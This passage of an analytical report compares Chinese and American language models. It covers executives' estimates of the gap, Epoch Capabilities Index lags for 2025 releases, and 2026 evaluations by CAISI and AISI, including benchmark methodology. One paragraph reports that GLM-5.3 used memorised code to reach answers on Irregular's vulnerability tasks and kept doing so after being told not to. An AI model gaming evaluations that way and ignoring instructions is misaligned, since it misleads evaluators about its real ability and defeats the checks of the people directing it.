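Baidu later made bolder claims. By August 2023 it claimed that Ernie Bot outperformed OpenAI's chatbot in Chinese, according to *ChatGPT’s rise has China scrambling to catch up* (Gordon, 2023). On 17 October 2023, the day BIS announced its tighter rules, Li demonstrated Ernie 4.0 in Beijing and said it had caught up with GPT-4 in general capabilities. Fortune (2023) reported that Ernie had more than 45 million users, compared with an estimated 180 million for ChatGPT.

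A claim that one named model equals another is easy to check. Within a month of its launch, Ernie 4.0 did much worse than GPT-4 on L-Squared and Zhang's office tasks, and Li's announcement was about seven months early by Epoch AI's index. In March 2024 Li claimed that Ernie beat GPT-4 at classical Chinese poetry, and the South China Morning Post (2024) noted that internet users had criticized Baidu's repeated claims of parity.

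By September 2024, Li thought market share mattered more than being ahead of competitors in time. He also expected the gap between models to widen. *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024), from the Chinese financial news service Wallstreetcn, summarises another talk to his staff in which he gave these views.

### Brad Smith of Microsoft

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told *Nikkei Asia* in an interview published on 21 April 2023 that three developers were "at the absolute forefront": OpenAI with Microsoft, Google, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). He said the lead could change a little during the year, but the gap was "almost always measured in months, not years". JW Insights and ThePrint also reported the remark. Two months later, Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote the opposite in *Foreign Affairs*: "years, not months".

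Smith was talking about the distance between the three leading organizations, two of which are American, so his remark covers the gap between Google and OpenAI as well as the one between Beijing and the United States. He compared the two countries directly at the Munich Security Conference, saying that the United States was ahead by only a matter of months, according to GZERO Media. He saw no reason to assume that either country would keep a lasting lead, and this time he also named Baidu as a competitor.

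Smith's choice of BAAI for third place was odd. BAAI's best-known system was WuDao 2.0, whose parameter count had impressed journalists more than it should have. Companies developed the Chinese models that came closest to the American ones in 2025. Smith gave no benchmark or other evidence for ranking BAAI so high. His estimate of "months" was still closer to Epoch AI's later measurements than "two or three years" was.

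### The statements in order

The table lists the statements in which company heads and officials put the gap in months or years, or claimed to have closed it. Li's claim of October 2023 is paraphrased.

| Date | Speaker | Words | What the speaker compared | Hedge | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | Robin Li, Baidu | "maybe two months at most" | Ernie Bot and ChatGPT | "maybe"; Baidu might never catch up | Promoting Baidu's chatbot and cloud services |
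| April 2023 | Brad Smith, Microsoft | "almost always measured in months, not years" | OpenAI with Microsoft, Google and BAAI | "almost always" | Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor |
| October 2023 | Robin Li, Baidu | Ernie 4.0 has caught up with GPT-4 | Two named models | None | Launching Ernie 4.0 |
| December 2023 | Gina Raimondo, US commerce secretary | "We're a couple of years ahead of China" | Supercomputing, AI technology and AI chips together | "a couple" | Seeking money to enforce the controls |
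| Between March 2023 and spring 2024 | Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | "two to three years behind" | AI capabilities in general | "my judgment" | Opposed US regulation of AI |
| April 2024 | Joe Tsai, Alibaba | "possibly two years behind" | Chinese and American language models | "possibly" or "probably", depending on the transcript | Explaining Alibaba's position to a shareholder |
| April 2024 | Gina Raimondo | "years behind what we have in the United States" | Huawei's phone chip | None | Defending the controls |
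| Probably May 2024 | Eric Schmidt | "two or three years probably" | AI in general | "probably" | As above |
| November 2024 | Eric Schmidt | "caught up or they're very close behind" | Qwen, probably Hunyuan, and the best American models | "it looks like" | As above |

Only the statements by Li, Smith and Tsai, and Schmidt's last statement, are clearly about language models or the organisations that develop them. Of these, only Tsai's supports a gap of years.

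### The speakers' interests

Tsai had a reason to bring up the chip controls, since US rules were a more comfortable explanation for Alibaba's disappointing cloud business than the company's own mistakes. In November 2023 Alibaba had cancelled plans to spin off its cloud division and blamed the tightened rules. Tsai was also answering questions from one of Alibaba's investors. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Alibaba co-founder and Chair* (2024) notes that the Norwegian fund owned almost 2% of the company, a stake worth $3.5 billion at the end of 2023.

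This motive does not explain the two-year estimate, though. Alibaba wanted customers for its own model, one of those Tsai was calling out of date, so his admission went against its commercial interest and is more credible than a boast would have been. But it may have done him little harm, since he described a good model mainly as a way to draw developers to Alibaba's cloud and said that Alibaba's shopping business could also build products on other companies' open-source models. Alibaba owns Le's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, but the paper's report matches the independent newsletter's on the main point.

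Li, by contrast, had a reason to call the gap small, because claiming a gap of two months, or none, helped Baidu sell Ernie to the public and to business customers. His public estimates were the lowest of all, and the one that anyone could test immediately turned out to be wrong. But he admitted to his own staff that Baidu might never catch up.

The size of the gap mattered to the American executives because of regulation. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other technology figures called for a six-month pause in the development of the most advanced AI. According to Gordon, Schmidt and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lobbied against American regulation of AI, arguing that it would slow innovation, and criticised the pause as a gift to China. *Microsoft president* (Capelouto, 2023) reports that Smith told a Semafor event he did not expect companies to stop their research. Nine days later he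 warned that a Chinese rival was only months away, which gave companies a reason to continue.

*Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create*, in the conservative American magazine The Dispatch, called Smith's remarks hypocritical because Microsoft had helped build up Chinese AI. That history affects how much sympathy Smith deserves, but it has no bearing on whether the gap was months or years.

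Schmidt used his estimate of "two to three years" to argue for speed, warning TIME that China would catch up "if we stop running", although a shorter gap would have suited that argument better. Toner, Xiao and Ding used almost the same figure to argue that Washington had time to regulate. Schmidt reversed his estimate in November 2024 but still argued for urgency, telling a Harvard audience that even a lead of a few months could matter if it decided who first built an AI with human-level abilities. Since he favoured speed whether China was three years behind or level, his policy is not evidence of which estimate he had better grounds for.

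Raimondo's claim that the US was "a couple of years ahead" helped her defend the export controls, which would have looked pointless if China had already caught up and unnecessary if it never could. She was also asking Congress for more money for BIS. Its budget was about $200 million, which she compared to the price of a few fighter jets and said had not grown in a decade. In the CBS interview, she also cited the gap between Huawei's chip and the best chips as proof that the controls worked. But Chinese chipmakers already trailed the leaders before October 2022, so the gap alone doesn't show how much of it the controls caused.

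## How far behind were the Chinese models released in 2025?

In November 2024 Eric Schmidt said that Chinese developers had caught up with the best American ones or were very close behind. Over the next 13 months DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai released at least eight major models. Epoch AI has scored seven of them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it also uses for American models. For each of the seven, the first US model to score at least as high had come out one to eight months earlier.

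### How the index puts models on one scale

Researchers replace benchmarks that have become too easy, so a model from 2023 and one from 2025 may have few useful tests in common. The index gets round this by linking many benchmarks, nearly 40 of them at the start, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that converts a model's ECI into the score it should get on that test. In its simplest form, such a curve is

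score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ECI − m)))

where m is the ECI at which a model gets half the answers right and k sets the steepness. On a benchmark with a steep curve, a few points of ECI take a model from failing most questions to passing most of them, so the test soon becomes too easy. A shallow curve separates models over a wider range.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The two models came out 413 days apart, on 20 June 2024 and 7 August 2025, so at that pace one point represents about three weeks of American progress. Each score is an estimate with a confidence interval, the range in which the true value plausibly lies.

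### The releases in order

The scores below come from an edition of the Epoch AI table that covers models up to December 2025. The lag at release is the time since the first US model that scored at least as high came out. The "place" column shows how many models already out at the Chinese model's release are above it in the Epoch AI ranking, counting updated versions of a model separately. These places are retrospective, since GPT-5 helps define the scale and most of these models came out before it or within weeks of it.

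| Model | Developer | Release | ECI (interval) | Place at release | First US model at least as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January | 139.33 (136.87–141.20) | 2nd | o1, 17 December 2024 | 34 days |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 29 April | 139.35 (134.19–141.30) | 9th | o1 | 133 days |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 12 July | 140.37 (137.40–142.49) | 17th | o1 | 207 days |
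| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | Alibaba | 25 July | 145.26 (141.93–148.42) | 5th | o3, 16 April 2025 | 100 days |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | Late July or early August | No score | – | – | – |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 24 September | 145.28 (139.81–153.20) | 6th | o3 | 161 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 6 November | 145.05 (142.80–146.99) | 10th | o3 | 204 days |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 1 December | 144.60 (140.97–147.18) | 16th | o3 | 229 days |

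The average of the seven lags is 153 days, or five months.

DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the top. It was a reasoning model, trained to write out long working before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the type in September 2024 with o1-preview and released the full o1 in December. R1 scored about three points less than o1 and more than every other model then available. It came out 46 days after o1, counting from 5 December, when OpenAI opened o1 to ChatGPT subscribers, rather than 17 December, when outside developers got access. After R1's release, DeepSeek's chatbot overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in the US app store, and Nvidia lost $593 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in US history.

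R1 is also evidence against the older estimates if they were forecasts. Schmidt said "two or three years probably" in about May 2024, when the highest-scoring US model was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 132.33. If he meant that China would need that long to match Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Chinese model should have reached 132 in 2026 or 2027, but R1 was seven points above that score by January 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen3 scored almost the same as R1 (139.35 against 139.33) but came out 99 days later. In that time American developers released seven models that scored higher than both, so the lag rose from 34 days for R1 to 133 for Qwen3, and the rank fell from second to ninth. Qwen3, whose full name is Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them on any one input.

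Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, has one of the longest lags in the table, but it was not a reasoning model, while every US model above it could reason before answering. It scored three points higher than GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, OpenAI's two non-reasoning models of early 2025. Kimi K2 was also not the best Chinese model on the day it came out, because DeepSeek had released an update of R1 on 28 May that scored 141.75.

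Alibaba's July model was the largest advance of the year. Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 scored almost six points more than the April model, with the same number of parameters. Alibaba made that gain in under three months, compared with about four for American developers at the pace described above. Only four models then available scored higher: OpenAI's o3 and o3-pro, xAI's Grok 4 and the June version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

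Z.ai's GLM-4.5 is harder to place because Epoch AI gives it no ECI score. Epoch AI dates the model to 5 August, although its table also lists a copy on another company's servers with a date of 27 July. A later edition of the table has scores for Z.ai's next two models. GLM-4.6, released on 30 September, scored 140.96. OpenAI's o3-mini, released on 31 January, scored 141.40, so GLM-4.6 was at least eight months behind. GLM-4.7, released on 22 December, scored 143.84. It was also at least eight months behind, since o3 and the smaller o4-mini, both released on 16 April, had higher scores. Z.ai seems to have trailed the other three Chinese developers, but the interval for GLM-4.6 is wide, from 132.50 to 147.47.

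After July the best Chinese score hardly changed. Qwen3-Max scored 0.02 points above the July model, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored slightly below it. In the same months the top American model was first o3-pro, at 148.75, then GPT-5, and then Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on 18 November and which scored 153.99. The gap between the newest Chinese model and the US leader was 3.5 points when Alibaba released its July model and 9.4 points when DeepSeek released V3.2. The lag grew from 100 to 229 days, an increase of exactly the number of days between those two releases.

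Among open-weight models, however, China led. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came out 75 days after R1 and scored 132.69, almost seven points lower. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August, scored 139.64, level with January's R1 and 5.6 points below the Qwen model that Alibaba had released 11 days earlier. On this index, the best models a company could run on its own servers in late 2025 were Chinese.

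### Two lags worked out

Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November, scored 145.05. OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.76, came out on 16 April, 204 days (6.7 months) earlier. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell about one point short of Kimi's score, at 144.03, and o4-mini, released the same day as o3, fell 0.13 points short, at 144.92.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 scored 145.26, and its first match is also o3. OpenAI released o3 on April 16 and the Qwen model came out on July 25, a gap of 100 days, or 3.3 months.

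Moonshot AI's model scored only 0.21 points lower than Alibaba's, but its lag is twice as long because it came out 104 days later. Measured from the announcement of o3 on 20 December 2024, the lags are 321 days for Moonshot AI's model and 217 days for Alibaba's.

The intervals make a larger difference. The table below repeats the calculation using the bottom and top of each Chinese model's interval instead of its score, with the US scores unchanged.

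| Model | Score used | First US model at least as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 141.93 (bottom) | o1, 17 December 2024 | 220 days |
| | 145.26 (estimate) | o3, 16 April 2025 | 100 days |
| | 148.42 (top) | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 45 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 142.80 (bottom) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | 226 days |
| | 145.05 (estimate) | o3 | 204 days |
| | 146.99 (top) | o3-pro | 149 days |

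The July Qwen model's estimated lag of three months could therefore be anywhere from six weeks to seven months. The US scores are also uncertain, and the Qwen model's interval overlaps those of o1 (140.02–143.92), Gemini 2.5 Pro (141.78–146.09), o3 (144.48–148.80) and Grok 4 (145.05–149.43). Grok 4 came out only 16 days before the Qwen model, and o1 came out seven months before it. The index cannot separate the Qwen model from these four with much confidence, though the overlap does not prove that they are equal.

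Qwen3-Max is the extreme case, with an interval more than 13 points wide, probably because few benchmark results were available for it. At the low end of that interval it would have been 281 days behind, and at the high end it would have been the best model in the world.

Even allowing for this uncertainty, the older estimates are too long for the 2025 releases. If every Chinese model is placed at the bottom of its interval, DeepSeek-V3.2 has the longest lag of the year at 349 days, which is less than half of two years.

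### Why 100 days is below the published minimum

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The calculation leaves out the first model from each country, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's first 7-billion-parameter model, because neither was likely to be at the true frontier.

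The July Qwen model's lag of 100 days and R1's of 34 are both shorter than four months. The written rule counts from the last day on which the leading US model was no more than a point better, and at first sight it does not explain why these lags are so short. Read literally, the rule starts the count when American developers moved past the Chinese model's level. For the Qwen model that was 16 April, when o3 was released, which again gives 100 days.

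The published range fits better if the clock starts earlier, at the release of the last US leader that the Chinese model had matched:

- For Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 that leader is the Gemini 2.5 Pro of 25 March, which scored 144.03. The gap is 122 days, or 4.0 months.
- For DeepSeek-R1 it is the pair that OpenAI released on 12 September 2024, o1-preview and o1-mini. The gap is 130 days, or 4.3 months.
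- For DeepSeek-V2 of 7 May 2024, at 125.54, it is GPT-4, at 125.76. The gap is 420 days, or 13.8 months, which rounds to the published maximum.

This is an inference from the numbers, and some cases don't fit it neatly. It fits the days when Chinese developers set a new record. If the gap were also counted between records, the gap to GPT-4 would have reached 18 months before Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B closed it in September 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, would have a gap of only three and a half months, although Epoch AI's ranking dates that model's score to its March 2025 update, when R1 had already passed it.

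The maximum of 14 months also depends on a very small difference in scores. Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 as the leading American model on 29 February 2024 with 126.57 points, 1.03 more than DeepSeek-V2 scored. If Claude 3 Opus had scored 0.03 points less, the two models would have counted as equal, and the gap in May 2024 would have been 68 days.

The lag of Alibaba's July model can reasonably be counted as either 100 or 122 days. American developers had passed its level 100 days before its release, and the newest leading US model it had clearly caught up with was 122 days old. The seven-month average probably uses the longer type of count, so a lag counted the shorter way would not be directly comparable with it.

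### OpenAI's o3 at the end of the year

As Epoch AI noted, no Chinese model had surpassed o3 as of December. The closest, Qwen3-Max, was 1.48 points short, too far to count as a match under the one-point allowance. By 31 December, 259 days (eight and a half months) had passed since OpenAI released o3, longer than the lag at release of any scored Chinese model in the table. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored even higher than o3.

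Whether o3 was unmatched depends on the edition of the index. By mid-2026 Epoch AI had re-estimated the scores, and those of the Chinese models released in late 2025 changed enough to affect the answer.

| Model | Edition of about the end of 2025 | Edition of mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 146.76 | 147.10 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking-2507 | 145.26 | 144.95 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.28 | 144.24 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 145.05 | 146.08 |
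| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 144.60 | 146.64 |

In the newer edition, DeepSeek-V3.2 is less than half a point below o3. With the one-point allowance, it matched o3 on 1 December 2025, after 229 days. Without the allowance, the first Chinese model to pass o3 was Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026, after 286 days. The second half of 2025, flat in the older edition, now shows a slow rise from 144.95 in July to 146.64 in December. DeepSeek-V3.2 had not changed between editions, so a difference of two points between two Chinese models, or between a Chinese and an American one, is too small to mean much.

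### How the stated estimates moved

Public estimates of the gap fell during the year. In a report on DeepSeek published on 7 March 2025, Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at the Washington think tank CSIS, wrote that the gap had "narrowed significantly" and that Washington could not realistically hope to stay more than "a year or two" ahead, however strict its chip rules. Lim (2025), in *Chinese advances like DeepSeek have ‘narrowed’ AI gap with U.S*, quoted the sentence correctly, but his opening paragraph turned Allen's limit on the size of the US lead into a claim that the lead could not last more than a few years.

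Allen's figure of a year or two for March 2025 is an upper limit, and it covers AI "taken broadly", not only language models. The two years at its upper end match the low end of the "at least two or three years" that Toner, Xiao and Ding had reported in 2023 as Chinese researchers' own estimate. Allen based his figure mainly on DeepSeek's improvements in algorithms and model design. US developers had found some of these independently, but he considered others "genuinely new".

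Two months later, on 8 May, Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) gave a much lower estimate with a clearer basis, putting Chinese models "approximately three to six months" behind. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on security threats, combined benchmark results and expert opinion with Elo scores, which come from a rating system borrowed from chess. Each user's vote moves points from the losing model to the winning one.

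The estimate agrees with the ECI. On 8 May the best Chinese model was Qwen3, and the first US model to score as high, o1, was 142 days old, or 4.7 months. Votes and test scores measure different things, so the agreement lends the estimate some support. The index gives less support to the analysts' view that the lag was shortening, since the lag at release had just risen from 34 days for R1 to 133 for Qwen3. It fell again in July and then rose until December.

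Recorded Future did not expect China to overtake the United States for good by 2030, although it thought Chinese models might do better at times or in some sectors. Its report drew a comparison with the Cold War "missile gap" and warned that Chinese advances, "whether real or speculative", were feeding American spending on AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay of 2023 had used the same comparison to argue that China was far behind, whereas Recorded Future argued that the gap was short.

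The third estimate came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On the first episode of CNBC's podcast *The Tech Download*, released on 16 January 2026, he said Chinese models were "maybe" only "a matter of months behind", closer than people had thought one or two years earlier (Gülen, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO claims China trails Western AI by only months*). He did not name a specific model or benchmark.

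The table lists the three statements alongside the index. The last column shows how long before that day a US model had first scored at least as high as the best Chinese model then available.

| Date | Speaker | Estimate | Grounds | Lag on the ECI that day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2025 | Gregory Allen, CSIS | A lead of more than "a year or two" is unrealistic | DeepSeek's technical advances | 2.6 months (R1 behind o1) |
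| 8 May 2025 | Recorded Future | Three to six months | Elo scores, benchmarks, expert views | 4.7 months (Qwen3 behind o1) |
| 16 January 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "A matter of months" | None given | 9.0 months (Qwen3-Max behind o3) |

All three statements are compatible with the measurements, but only Recorded Future's estimate was precise enough that the measurements could have contradicted it. "A matter of months" would have been true of a lag of either three months or nine. The statements also became more favorable to China while the lag on the index grew, which suggests that surprise at R1 influenced opinion more than any particular month's scores did.

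Other executives went further. Neowin's *Google AI chief warns China is only months behind Western models* quotes Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as saying that China was "right there on AI models", well ahead of the United States on energy and far behind on chips. Huang separated the layers that Raimondo had combined in her estimate of a "couple of years". He also had a commercial interest, because export controls restricted Nvidia's chip sales to Chinese customers.

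Hassabis said Chinese developers had shown that they could catch up and stay very close to the frontier, but he doubted that they could "innovate something new beyond the frontier". "I don't think that's been shown yet," he said. His example of such an innovation was the transformer, the design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all large language models use. The techniques that Allen called "genuinely new" are consistent with his view, because making a transformer run more efficiently is a much smaller advance than inventing its successor. By that standard, most American laboratories have not innovated beyond the frontier either. Hassabis was repeating the slipstream argument that Toner, Xiao and Ding had made in 2023, but without their estimate of the lag in years.

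## Why do measurements of the gap still disagree in late 2026?

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said Chinese models were "a matter of months" behind. Over the rest of the year, several organisations and researchers published estimates ranging from a 3% gap to an eight-month lag.

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, published its figure in March, using Arena, a leaderboard on which users choose between two answers without knowing which models wrote them. CAISI published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and GLM-5.2 in July. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which does similar work, covered the same two models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, also from July, but only on hacking tasks.

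Estimates of the gap use different tests. In October Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, compared scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). Barry used a cybersecurity version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. On 3 December Raschka measured the gap in days on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

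| Date (2026) | Evaluator | Chinese model | Gap to the best US models | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Stanford | Highest on Arena | 2.7%, or 39 points | Users' votes |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Nine benchmarks in five fields |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, about 6 months older | Nine benchmarks in four fields |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Hacking |
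| 5 October | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | LiveBench |
| 16 October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Hacking |
| 3 December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

The rows differ in model, date, unit and subject, so most of them do not contradict each other. CAISI and AISI asked nearly the same question about GLM-5.2, and both judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. AISI used its short tasks and CAISI used a mix of benchmarks.

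### One model, several lags

GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026. Evaluators matched it with American models released anywhere from 19 days to almost seven months earlier.

| Basis | US model judged similar | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim about coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 to 61 days |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 months |
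| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 months |
| AISI, simulated attacks on a network | Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7 months |

The shortest estimate of the lag comes from the developer, Z.ai. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, CAISI's held-out programming benchmark. Opus 4.6, which was older than both models Z.ai had named, scored 60%.

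### The choice of tests

DeepSeek's technical report on V4 Pro compares it with American models on benchmarks DeepSeek selected. CAISI read those results as putting V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On its own suite, CAISI found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved.

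| Benchmark | Held out? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (programming) | Yes | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | No | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | No | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience | No | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | No | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | No | 100 | 92 | 97 |
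| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | No | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | No | 99 | 94 | 96 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four public benchmarks but trailed it by 16 or 17 points on the two held-out ones. One explanation is that V4 Pro had seen public questions, or very similar ones, in training.

The security company Irregular found direct evidence of this kind of memory in a later Chinese model, GLM-5.3, when it planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes this code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed a finding the model had already made. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the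 code is already in the model's parameters. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to.

Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too, so memorisation also inflates American scores. It could explain a six-month difference between two suites only if it inflated Chinese scores more, and Irregular's findings do not show whether it does.

Memorization also can't explain the whole pattern in the table. The widest gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, 39 points, is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public. The three mathematics contests left little room for a gap because all three models scored above 90%. V4 Pro did worst on tests that were both difficult and far from saturated, and two of those happened to be private. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks may therefore have made its model look better even if no test material leaked.

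Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 in July raised the same problem. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (scaling01, 2026), a pseudonymous newsletter post, counted 35 benchmarks in the company's announcement. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent (doing many-step tasks with software tools), and none tested hacking, biology or long documents. The list is therefore a better guide to how well Kimi K3 builds web pages than to its general level.

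### From scores to a scale of ability

Evaluators who combine benchmarks need a rule for weighing a hard test against an easy one. CAISI and Epoch AI both use item response theory, which psychologists developed for examinations. It estimates the ability of the candidates and the difficulty of the questions together, from the record of who answered what correctly. In CAISI's version,

p = σ(θ − δ)

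where p is the probability that a particular model solves a particular task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If a model's ability θ equals a task's difficulty δ, its probability p of solving the task is one half. A computer then searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of all the models on all the tasks. For its May evaluation, CAISI used 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones that it no longer ran on new models.

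Under the formula, the odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂ attempt the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out and the ratio of their odds is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). A given difference in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task.

CAISI publishes θ on a scale of points, on which GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro 800. In May it wrote that 200 points triple the odds, which makes GPT-5.5's odds 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high as V4 Pro's. In July it wrote that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, which gives 10^(460/400), or about 14. The two statements differ only by rounding, since 200 points multiply the odds by 3.16 under the July one. Each score also has a margin of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the gap is between about 420 and 500 points, and the July conversion gives a ratio between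 11 and 18.

A ratio of 14 means something different for an easy task and a hard one.

| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance, at 14 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

Averages over many tasks hide the ratio between the two models' odds of solving a task. If half of a benchmark's tasks came from the first row and half from the last, V4 Pro would solve 46% of them and GPT-5.5 56%. The odds calculated from those averages differ by a factor of only 1.5.

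GPT-5.5 solved every task in OTIS-AIME 2025, so the ratio there has no finite value. On the other eight benchmarks in CAISI's table, it is much smaller than 14, for example about five on CTF-Archive-Diamond and about 1.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Mixed difficulty accounts for some of this, but the formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability in everything. V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 in mathematics and was far behind in hacking, so its 800 points fall somewhere between its stronger and weaker skills.

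Epoch AI's formula for the ECI also includes a steepness for each benchmark, so a benchmark that separates strong models from weak ones poorly has less influence on the result. CAISI treats every task as equally good at separating models, and says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. The two indexes can therefore rank models differently from the same results.

### From a scale to a length of time

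An evaluator with a score for every model still has to convert a gap in points into months. scaling01 did this for Kimi K3 in four ways on each of two indexes. The four ways are to use the release date of the American model scoring just above Kimi K3, use the date of the one scoring just below, interpolate between the two dates, or fit a curve through each country's leading models and measure the time between the curves.

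| Lag of Kimi K3, in months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest US model above | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| To the nearest US model below | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Interpolated between the two | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| Between fitted trends | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The four methods give estimates within two months of each other on either index, and the choice of index matters more than the choice of method. scaling01 attributes the difference between the indexes to what they contain. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the weight of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese developers have recently done well at both. scaling01 treats that index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as a measure of general ability. Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3, so scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.53 (90% interval 153.87 to 158.21) from the benchmark results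 then available.

The fitted trend gives the longest lag on both indexes because it smooths out sudden jumps. It is the better guide to China's position if Kimi K3 was an unusually good release that Moonshot AI's rivals would not repeat. But if Kimi K3 marked a lasting acceleration, the trend already overstated the lag when scaling01 drew it.

CAISI relies on trends too. In its July assessment, it counts a model as part of a country's frontier if the model is more capable than every earlier one from that country. It then fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1 of late 2024. The eight-month gap in the May evaluation is how far the American line tends to lead the Chinese one, and V4 Pro's similarity to GPT-5 implies about the same gap.

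### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI chose the tests on which V4 Pro looked eight months behind instead of two. Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls, a reader could suspect it of picking benchmarks on which DeepSeek's model does badly. CAISI says it committed to the suite in advance and did not select benchmarks by their results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA Diamond to show that it was running the model correctly.

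This is a good answer to the charge of picking tests after the fact. Other objections remain.

CAISI weighted five fields equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning among the nine benchmarks it ran on V4 Pro. That one test may therefore carry up to a fifth of the total weight, while three mathematics contests share another fifth. CAISI fixed the weights beforehand, but that doesn't make them right. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, because it has to stay secret to be useful. CAISI promised in May to publish a fuller description.

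A chart in the May evaluation compares the benchmarks DeepSeek chose with a group from CAISI's suite "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". CAISI chose the suite in advance but picked that group based on the results, so the chart exaggerates the contrast. The eight-month estimate of the gap does not depend on the chart.

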